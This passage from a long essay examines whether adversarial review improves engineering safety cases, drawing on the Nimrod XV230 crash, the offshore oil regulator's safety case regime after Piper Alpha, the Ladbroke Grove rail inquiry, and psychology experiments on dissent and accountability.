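BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave himself ranked three possible sources of fuel. But he had no doubt about the duct, which was the subject of H73. In a fuller statement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss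 of Nimrod XV230*, BAE acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures between 2001 and 2004, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. Haddon-Cave had written that BAE was "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer as *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would try to learn from it. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for the mistakes. In April 2010 the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate its aviation independently.

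### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave mainly blamed a "general malaise". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to document a conclusion they already held. In the 2017 speech he called the wider result "paper safety", a culture that produced documents at the expense of real safety.

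He also listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. They were too long, used obscure language, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft were often "archaeology", a search through decades-old design records, and ignored how the aircraft had aged since. Project teams routinely outsourced the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The cost was out of proportion to the risks, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had too little input. Safety cases were written to satisfy a regulation and then went unused. Audits examined the process and not the substance. Finally, the writers argued that the aircraft was safe when they should have examined why it might not be, which made the conclusion a self-fulfilling prophecy.

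The last of these is close to Leveson's objection, but Haddon-Cave, unlike Leveson, still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case for an old system should concentrate on finding hazards and argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. His proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" follows the same thinking.

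Even an audit confined to process should have caught the missing Independent Safety Advisor if it was done carefully, because the absence was itself a failure of process. But an auditor interested only in process would also have found reports, handover meetings and signatures, and might have been satisfied with those.

Haddon-Cave thought that Kelly's article *Are Safety Cases Working?* should be compulsory reading for people who produce safety cases. It describes seven traps, two of which fit the Nimrod closely. One is to claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably dealt with and refer the reader to the hazard log, when the log doesn't fully support that claim. The other is an imbalance of skills, in which an organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can critique it. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, Kelly thinks a safety case regime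 stays healthy only if someone challenges the claims and assumptions.

### Bias, incentives or neglect

Neglect describes the failures of BAE and QinetiQ better than confirmation bias does. A biased engineer would have examined H73 and found reasons to think the duct was safe, but BAE never properly assessed the hazard. QinetiQ never opened the reports, so it could not have misread them.

Some of the errors look like bias. The safety case described fuel leaks as "improbable" and estimated that a leak from a coupling would occur once in a million flying hours, though the RAF's own experience showed that leaks were far more frequent. The project team's decision to call H73 tolerable may be another example, although carelessness could also explain it.

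The belief that the aircraft was safe also helps to explain the neglect. Unlike Wason's students, who tested a wrong idea badly, the people working on the Nimrod had so little doubt that testing hardly seemed worth the trouble.

Incentives explain much of the rest. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes an organisation ordered to cut costs by 20 percent in five years while it supported operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but that by 2004 their careers depended on controlling their budgets. The project team leader, whose job was described as "awesome" in scope, said he had felt abandoned when the MOD removed a tier of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted these pressures as a partial explanation for the failures of two officers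 on the team, but not as an excuse. BAE's failure to disclose the open hazards is also hard to attribute to bias, because Haddon-Cave found that it was deliberate.

Neglect, made easier by the assumption of safety and the pressure on budgets, therefore seems to be the best single explanation. This judgment covers one case and relies on an investigator who knew that H73 was the hazard that had mattered, whereas in 2004 it was one entry among many. Even so, the first remedy for neglect was for someone to read BAE's reports, count the open hazards and refuse to sign, which takes much less work than adversarial review.

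### What a hostile reviewer could have found

The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several false or missing statements in the safety case. The last column below is an inference about how a reviewer might have exposed each one if the MOD had hired that person to prove the safety case wrong, with access to the aircraft, its records and its crews.

| In the safety case | In reality | A way to find out |
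|---|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression reduce the risk in the compartment. | The compartment had neither. | Look inside, or check the drawings. |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning. | Ask a crew. |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others. | Inspect the duct. |
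| Fuel leaks are improbable. | There were 30 leaks from couplings a year in 1988, and by 2006 one a fortnight on operational aircraft. | Read the maintenance records. |
| Nothing about fuel from the overflow valve reaching the compartment. | Fuel had escaped from the valve during earlier refuelling, and could run back along the fuselage and in through the joints. | Ask air and ground crews where spilled fuel goes. |

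A competent engineer could have made each of these checks without a new theory of accidents. *DesCert: Design for Certification* (2022), a report on assurance methods, argues that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should never meet outside the combustion chamber. A reviewer who began with that requirement would have asked what was hot, when it was hot and how fuel could get there. Those questions lead to most of the entries in the table.

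The overflow valve would have been the hardest to find, because the safety case contained no false statement about it to check. A reviewer would have needed to know how fuel behaved on the outside of a Nimrod, however aggressively they read the document. The people most likely to know were at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, but none of them had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

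Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have led the MOD to deal with the fire risk and would have prevented the accident. The first claim seems very likely. Preventing the accident would also have depended on the MOD acting on what it learned, and its record was poor. It had failed to learn from XV227, an aircraft on which a duct had actually ruptured.

It had also ignored an independent review of the whole Nimrod fleet, carried out in 1998 by a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. The team's main concerns were staffing, declining experience and the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and it said the aircraft would need highly attentive management to remain safe. These concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later, Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns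 from the rank and file at Kinloss. By then the Inspectorate no longer existed because of the MOD's reorganisations.

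## Regulators as challengers in offshore oil and British rail

QinetiQ could have refused to endorse BAE's work on the Nimrod, but it could not have grounded the aircraft. Britain's offshore regulator has more power. Since the end of November 1995, the law has barred oil companies in British waters from operating an offshore installation, whether a production platform or a mobile drilling rig, until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Acceptance by a regulator is the oldest form of compulsory challenge to a safety case, and the offshore regulator counted the results of its early objections.

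### What Lord Cullen recommended after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The energy secretary, Wakeham (1990), told Parliament that Cullen had found failures of communication and weak management control behind the explosion. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

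Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of Occidental. Cullen mainly criticised them for paying too little attention to how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that there had been eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's view that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two figures evidently covered different groups of inspectors.

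The government accepted all of Cullen's 106 recommendations. The main one was that operators should make a formal safety assessment of every installation and submit it to the regulator as a safety case. The case would cover the company's safety management, control of major hazards, a temporary refuge and the means of escape. New installations would not start work until the regulator had accepted the case. Cullen wanted goals to replace most of the detailed rules. He also wanted a single regulator with specialist inspectors, inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), operators would have to update their cases at regular intervals and after any significant change.

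### How acceptance works

The resulting regulations, made in 1992, require the company to show that its arrangements for managing safety are adequate and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risks of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that the first assessors usually raised a concern informally and then, if necessary, in a written Issue Note. A company had to resolve a Level 1 note before HSE would accept its case, and a Level 2 note might prevent acceptance. Lower levels covered requests for information and reports of progress. A case manager made a recommendation and senior managers decided. HSE undertook to give a company the chance to deal with any objection before rejecting its case, and the company could ask HSE's governing body to review a refusal.

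The regulator is now the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. Its staff make an initial review, and HSE instructs them to return any case with a limited prospect of acceptance. Specialists in subjects such as diving and electrical control systems then assess the case. They use forms published in HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*, so a company can see beforehand what they will look for. This should prevent some avoidable objections, but it also makes it easier to write a case to suit the form.

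Australia adopted a similar regime after Piper Alpha. Wilkinson explains that in both countries the law sets rules for what a safety case must contain, the company chooses its own arguments, and the regulator scrutinises them. He thought both regulators had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past.

### What the regulator's objections changed

Companies submitted 216 safety cases for existing British installations by the deadline in November 1993. By the end of March 1995, HSE had finished assessing 92 of them. It had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of these.

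HSE then checked how companies had responded to the notes in a limited number of cases. About 10 percent of the notes had led to tangible safety improvements (engineering changes or significant changes to management systems). Another 45 percent led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 percent led it to supply more information. In most of these other cases, the company was probably defending its existing safety case rather than correcting it. The rate of improvement may be higher for serious objections, because HSE does not say whether the sample included the lower levels of note, many of which only asked for information.

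One improvement for every ten serious notes may still be a good return. If that rate held for all 588 notes, they produced nearly 60 improvements. The major changes HSE lists cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. The owner of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE raised the possibility of catastrophic mooring failure. Another owner could not show that the crew of a drilling rig could pump out the lower hull if it flooded, so it agreed to fit more valve controls and a backup battery. On a third installation, the crew's route to the lifeboats got extra heat protection.

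The owner of another drilling rig could not show that the risks to people on board were tolerable, and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK. HSE had not yet had to issue a final refusal to any company, but this owner presumably expected one.

HSE's list does not show who first noticed each problem. Some companies may have known about a weakness for years and acted only when a regulator asked about it. The crew benefits either way, but only a problem that the company had missed or explained away would show that the review had corrected the company's bias.

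HSE also argued that the prospect of scrutiny makes companies assess their installations more thoroughly before they submit their safety cases, and that this indirect effect might be as great as the direct one. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". The idea is plausible, but nobody had measured the effect, and HSE was evaluating its own work. It did hire researchers from Aberdeen University to survey 21 companies in the industry. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to Cullen's report.

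The researchers also collected 1,102 questionnaires from offshore workers, 72 percent of whom said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. Nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so the workers' confidence is poor evidence that the cases were good.

When HSE revised the regulations in 2005, it hoped to move a significant share of its assessors' time from assessing documents to inspection and verification, where it expected greater benefits for safety. In an evaluation for HSE, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, Burger (2019) found that most of the companies, safety representatives and regulators who responded considered a safety case the most effective way to control major hazards. They also reported that the documents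 were still getting longer and less usable.

Judging by Burger's cost figures, little of the effort goes into challenge. Moving 320 installations to the new regulations of 2015 cost companies about £43 million, or £134,000 per installation. The regulator charged them about £2.6 million for assessing the safety cases, or £8,000 per installation. These cases were mostly updates to ones it had already accepted, so a first assessment would presumably take more work.

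### Why accident rates do not settle the matter

Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim. He was right to ask for a source, but the HSE figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they cannot be used to tell whether accidents became rarer when it was introduced.

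Disasters are also too rare for their frequency to show whether safety cases work. Suppose that without safety cases the North Sea would have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average, and that safety cases halve that rate. The chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster would be 61 percent with safety cases and 37 percent without them, so two disaster-free decades would be weak evidence that safety cases work. A disaster-free record would have to last about 120 years to be 20 times as likely with safety cases as without them.

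A single disaster can also dominate the statistics. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* describes safety in the British sector as normally of a high standard, but finds that major disasters had pushed up the number of deaths. The calculated death rate therefore depends heavily on whether the period includes 1988. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson points out that a company's record on them does not correlate with its control of fires and explosions.

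Much else changed after Piper Alpha. The government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, and companies made many engineering changes without waiting for the new law. According to the Aberdeen researchers, the industry had spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion in response to the disaster and Cullen's report by the end of 1995, only about half of it because of the safety case regulations. This split is uncertain because companies found it hard to say why they had spent the money.

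With too few accidents to study, HSE used the risk calculations in 13 safety cases instead. These implied four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, and their owners were already modifying them extensively, partly for commercial reasons. The figures also came from the companies' own staff and contractors, so if confirmation bias made a company too optimistic about its improvements, HSE's estimate would be too optimistic as well.

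HSE had similar trouble evaluating verification, in which independent specialists check an installation's safety-critical equipment. It funded a study to compare verification with the certificates that installations had needed before. The researchers could not separate the effect of verification from everything else that had changed, and had too little data on costs, so the comparison relied on interviews instead.

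The remaining evidence is mostly opinion. In a 2003 review for HSE, the consultancy Vectra examined the literature on the regime's perceived benefits and disadvantages. In the passages Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

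Vectra's finding counts against Leveson's fear that writing a safety case distracts people from looking for hazards. It is weaker evidence about adversarial review, because Vectra attributed the improvement largely to the company's own systematic assessment, which might have happened even if the regulator had accepted every case unread. But companies might not have done the assessment if they had known that nobody would read the result.

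### The Ladbroke Grove findings on audit

On 5 October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London and 31 people died. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the crash too. Britain's railways also had safety cases by then, and witnesses described many of them as bureaucratic documents written to satisfy the regulations. An assistant chief inspector of railways, quoted by Haddon-Cave, called the use of outside consultants to write them "completely ineffective".

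The most damaging evidence on review came from Major Holden, a former railway inspector. He told Cullen that audits did not probe deeply enough and "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening in practice. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Holden thought some lacked the skill and others believed their job was only to check compliance with a case that had already been accepted. Haddon-Cave saw the same weakness in audits of military safety cases.

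Holden's second explanation is that acceptance itself creates a hazard. Once accepted, a safety case can change from an argument that a reviewer may reject into the standard against which auditors judge the company. An auditor who treats it as the standard has no occasion to notice that it is wrong.

### Finding hazards and checking compliance

The offshore evidence comes from a regulator describing its own successes, and the railway evidence from witnesses explaining what had gone wrong before a fatal crash, so we would expect some of the contrast between them. The evidence also covers different stages of review, since HSE's assessors were deciding whether to accept a safety case and Holden was talking mainly about audits of accepted ones.

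Still, the offshore assessors included specialists who could question an engineering calculation, and they could keep a rig out of British waters. Until the end of 2000, the owner of Britain's railway tracks, Railtrack, decided whether to accept the train operators' safety cases, even though those operators were its customers. HSE decided only whether to accept Railtrack's own safety case.

HSE also used its assessment of each offshore case to plan inspections of the installation, for example to test the emergency arrangements or confirm that the company had done the work it promised. Holden's auditors often did not make such checks. But site visits alone are not enough. Inspectors visited Piper Alpha and found faults, but did not pay enough attention to how Occidental managed safety.

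Timing was a weakness offshore as well. Companies had to submit a separate safety case during the design of a new installation, and HSE complained that some of the first 13 arrived too late for its assessment to affect the project significantly. This was partly because the law was new, but engineers also settle the details of a design gradually, so a case detailed enough to assess properly is likely to come when changes are already expensive. Leveson's complaint about late safety cases therefore applies even to a regime that requires them early.

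A regulator can find faults by checking compliance as well as by looking for hazards, and some of HSE's compliance checks worked well. On two drilling rigs, HSE found that the mud/gas separator, which removes gas from the drilling fluid, did not meet UK standards. One owner replaced the separator and the other modified it. This check could expose a fault because the standard came from outside the safety case. Holden's auditors took their standard from the safety case itself, so their audit left out any hazard that the safety case's author had missed.

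On another drilling rig, HSE found fundamental flaws in how the owner had calculated the risks. The owner did substantial further work to identify hazards and resubmitted parts of the safety case. An auditor who only checked whether the crew was following the original case could have missed these flaws.

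## What experiments show about assigned dissent and accountability

HSE could not separate the effect of its objections from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha. Psychologists can do this on a small scale by giving everyone the same evidence and varying only who argues against it, or when people learn that they will have to explain themselves. Hardly any of these experiments used a safety case, but they test several things that adversarial review depends on, beginning with whether a reader notices that something is missing.

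### Missing branches in a fault tree

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 that used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full diagram had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh category called "all other problems". One group of students saw the full diagram, and two smaller groups saw versions missing three branches. The researchers warned all the students that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

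Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems" and another 39 percent under starting, ignition and mischief. Other students saw the diagram without those three branches. If they had noticed the gap, they should have moved the missing failures into "all other problems", raising it to 46.8 percent. It rose only to 14 percent, and the students assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

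| Participants | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which is a little harsh. The mechanics overlooked more than half of the missing failures, but they accounted for about 41 percent, compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same diagram. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, though they still did not adjust fully.

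In a second study, people who saw an incomplete diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, so leaving out branches can make the whole system look more reliable. Squair cited this research against GSN. A reviewer who opens a finished argument diagram is in much the same position as the mechanics. The imaginary pump's argument has branches for a wrong dose and a loss of power, so a reviewer who starts there will probably think hard about flow rates and batteries, and may never think about air in the infusion line.

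The experiment may overstate the problem, because participants were asked for estimates and were not told to look for missing branches. Still, reviewers could take a simple precaution by listing the hazards they expect before they open the diagram, then comparing their list with it.

Slovic and colleagues also list common ways experts overlook a path to disaster, which would make useful prompts. One is to assume that backup systems will fail independently. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Another is to miss how one part of a system affects the rest. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

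### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be careful does not help much. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. The researchers first lectured them for 20 minutes on probability and urged them to choose odds that matched their accuracy. Answers given at odds of 50 to 1 or higher were right 83 percent of the time, when they should have been right at least 98 percent of the time.

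In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about capital punishment and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and got others to consider the opposite. In the first experiment, this meant asking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the general appeal to fairness did in both experiments. It also worked without an explicit instruction, when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

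An engineer could ask the same question about the hospital's report of a pump that died early. Would the engineer have looked for a reason to dismiss an equally thin but favorable report on the battery?

The technique can also reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a figure they have just seen. A reviewer of the Nimrod safety case would have read the estimate that a coupling leaks once in a million flying hours, and might have thought once in a hundred thousand a daring suggestion. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by such a figure if they listed arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the figure and of the counter-arguments simply added together. This suggests that listing objections offsets the first number's influence without removing it.

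Considering the opposite takes almost no effort, and authors can do it alone before they commit to a conclusion. It mainly improves how people interpret evidence they already have. The pump's engineers could not have learned from it how a two-year-old battery behaves, although it might have prompted them to find out.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Church began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood in 1587, for example by alleging that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Management researchers use the name for a person assigned to attack a group's plan. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose a rival plan.

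Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the existing experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply taking expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later wrote that past research had found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than expert advice without conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two techniques in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. For a safety case, the extra time would probably be worthwhile, since bad assumptions can do so much damage.

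Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that people could get the benefits of disagreement by acting it out. The Spirituality & Health article gives her account of two experiments. In the first, participants sat behind partitions, communicated only by computer, and decided how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. The messages they received from the rest of their group were scripted. All participants initially favoured less than $150,000. In some groups everyone agreed, while in others one member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

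Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Compared with them, those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. If the people who wrote a safety case reacted this way to a review, they would think of more defences for it than if the reviewer had sincerely disagreed. Nemeth concludes that the technique does the reverse of what its supporters want. However, she compares it with sincere dissent, so her result doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic at all.

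The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate's real opinion matters. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenter typed dissenting comments from a script. The accomplice was a sincere dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three, where the advocate's real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the script, or known to match it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones. Results were equally poor with all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one known to agree with the script, so being asked to play the part seems to have cancelled the benefit of dissent.

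*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result for how people search for information. The experiment involved 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Genuine disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Confidence partly explained this, presumably because people who face real disagreement become less sure of themselves and look further.

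These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared assigned critics with unchallenged expert advice, while the later studies compared them with people who really disagreed. An assigned critic could well be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

Nemeth's experiments also leave out the most important part of a safety reviewer's work, which is finding problems. Her dissenters followed a script, so nobody could discover anything, and the listeners varied in how they reacted to someone they knew to be playing a role. If a reviewer inspects a Nimrod and finds gaps in the insulation of a hot duct, the gaps are there even if the project team resents the reviewer. Sincerity should matter more in disputes about judgement, such as whether a fire risk is tolerable.

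Choosing reviewers who already have doubts is one way to get sincere dissent. The crews at RAF Kinloss, for example, had real worries about the Nimrod fleet.

Effort may partly substitute for authentic dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm's practice after it chooses a stock. Its staff spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong, then have to answer questions about what they wrote. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". Her praise is hard to reconcile with her finding that assigning the role removes the benefit, and it is an impression of one firm. But the firm's staff have days to look for problems, while her accomplices could only type from a script.

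### Two advocates before a biased judge

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing advocates could reduce a decision-maker's existing bias. Participants judged a criminal case, and the researchers had led some of them to expect a particular verdict. The facts then came either from a single presenter or from two advocates, one for each side. The expectation influenced the judgments less when there were two advocates.

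This is encouraging for a regulator who expects an aircraft to be safe because it has flown for 30 years. But the experimenters controlled the facts and gave both advocates a fair chance to present them, whereas a safety case's author usually has far more time and information than its critic. Burger's cost figures suggest the same imbalance offshore. A poorly equipped critic could even do harm, because a safety case that survives a weak attack may look stronger than it is.

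### Accountability before and after commitment

Nemeth's listeners defended themselves against a critic they knew was acting. People may also become defensive when they have to justify themselves to someone sincere, and the timing seems to matter. In 1989 Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people about controversial issues and told some of them they would have to justify their views to another person. Some participants listed their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards.

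Participants who had not yet stated a position moved towards the other person's opinion if they knew it. If they did not know it, they thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections. Participants who had already stated a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse. People are most likely to criticise their own thinking if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about a particular outcome.

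A safety regulator may well be such an audience. But the author usually knows which conclusion the company needs and has committed to it in writing before the reviewer sees the finished document. If engineers react as Tetlock's participants did, late objections will mostly produce better justifications. HSE's figures fit this prediction, since its notes led to clarifications far more often than to tangible improvements. The figures don't prove it, because some objections may have been mistaken and the clarifications correct.

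The same research gives some support to HSE's belief that the prospect of scrutiny made companies assess their installations more thoroughly. The effect should be strongest for a new design, where the engineers still have decisions to make. The owner of a platform that had operated for years had probably made up its mind.

Reviewers are accountable too. QinetiQ's reviewers could easily guess that the Nimrod project team wanted a signature, and they seem to have had little fear of being asked how they had reached their opinion. An organisation could tell its reviewers at the start that they will have to explain to someone outside the project what they examined and why it convinced them. The questions would have to be substantive, because a form listing the documents they had read would only create another of the paper trails that Major Holden complained about.

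Tetlock and his colleagues measured what people thought, and participants who stuck to their positions had little to lose. The owner of the floating platform was also committed to its safety case, but it could not operate the platform without HSE's acceptance, and it replaced six mooring lines. A reviewer with power over the decision can get a hazard fixed without changing the author's mind.

### Studies of people reviewing safety arguments

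Controlled studies of how well people review real safety arguments are scarce. The most informative figures come from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, although the study was not meant to compare reviewers. Two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought faulty. The cases covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and a proposal to manage European airspace as a whole. The two reviewers then agreed on which criticisms were sound.

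| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. The figures for the vertical separation safety case exaggerate the disagreement, because it contains the same bad inference many times and reviewer A stopped marking that inference after the first few. But leaving out that type of fallacy makes the agreement worse, because none of the 13 others found in that safety case was found by both reviewers.

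The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A found four of the eight fallacies that reviewer B found. If A found about half of all the fallacies, the argument contained about 20, six of which both reviewers missed. The true number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to spot, and reviewers tend to miss the same difficult ones. A second independent reviewer therefore seems well worth having, whether or not either reviewer is adversarial.

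Both reviewers did notice one serious omission in the whole-airspace arguments, which left out interactions between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. The researchers had chosen safety cases that people without expert knowledge could analyse, so non-specialists can evidently notice some gaps. This gap follows a familiar pattern, in which an author assumes that the whole must be safe because each part is, but knowing such patterns would not have led a reader to the overflow valve on a Nimrod.

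Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They left out wishful thinking because it is very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. This makes sense for a checklist, but it also shows how little trace an author's bias may leave in the text. They kept the fallacy of claiming that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of them. The claim becomes acceptable if the author can point to a thorough search that found none, so the reviewer has to ask how the engineers searched.

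Software cannot take over much of this work. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed putting assurance arguments into a form computers can check, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. None of the types of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly a fault of logical form, the kind a proof checker detects. In Graydon's example, a program told that a fictional company called the Desert Bank is a bank, and that banks are next to rivers, will conclude that the company is next to a river.

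Graydon proposed experiments that would time volunteers as they reviewed arguments, count the logical faults they missed and measure how much assessors agreed about the evidence. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials with students and professional engineers to see whether their list improved accuracy. Neither plan would compare reviewers told to attack an argument with reviewers told to assess it. Researchers could make this comparison by writing a plausible safety case for a system whose faults they already know, then giving both groups the same documents and the same amount of time.

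### From the laboratory to an engineering team

Strigini's *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* draws on psychology textbooks to examine how an assessor can guard against errors in expert judgement. Slovic and colleagues describe a case in which engineers made such errors about a measurable quantity. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had that chance, and the errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

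The results on omission probably apply best to safety review, because the mechanics were experts reading a diagram in their own field, as a reviewer does. The results on devil's advocates apply less well, because a safety reviewer may have months to inspect equipment and request tests, and could win an argument with a measurement. The experiments on accountability fall in between. Engineers who have spent years on a design are surely more committed to it than someone who stated an opinion a few minutes ago, but a failed test is also harder to explain away than an objection.

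Even a long expert review may show only that the original experts were too confident. The US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance that a nuclear reactor's core would melt. A review committee was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much," and had no better range to offer.

Sincere dissent may also work less well among colleagues than it did in Nemeth's laboratory, where the participants never had to work together again. Rice Business describes research on real companies which found that disagreement about strategy among senior managers led to worse decisions and performance, partly because managers who left a meeting feeling they had been in a conflict stopped listening to the other side. A quarrel with an outside safety reviewer should do less damage, because the reviewer does not have to run the company with the people who wrote the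 safety case. But the reviewer still depends on them for records, test results and access to the system.

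## Asking authors to argue that the system is unsafe

The people who write a safety case already have the records, test results and access that an outside reviewer has to ask for. They could probably find many of its faults if they had a reason to look. Squair suggested giving them a reason by making them argue that their own system was unsafe. The software company BlackBerry QNX later did roughly that with a real product. An earlier proposal from the Nimrod Review, the "risk case", was much less demanding.

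### How "risk case" changed its meaning

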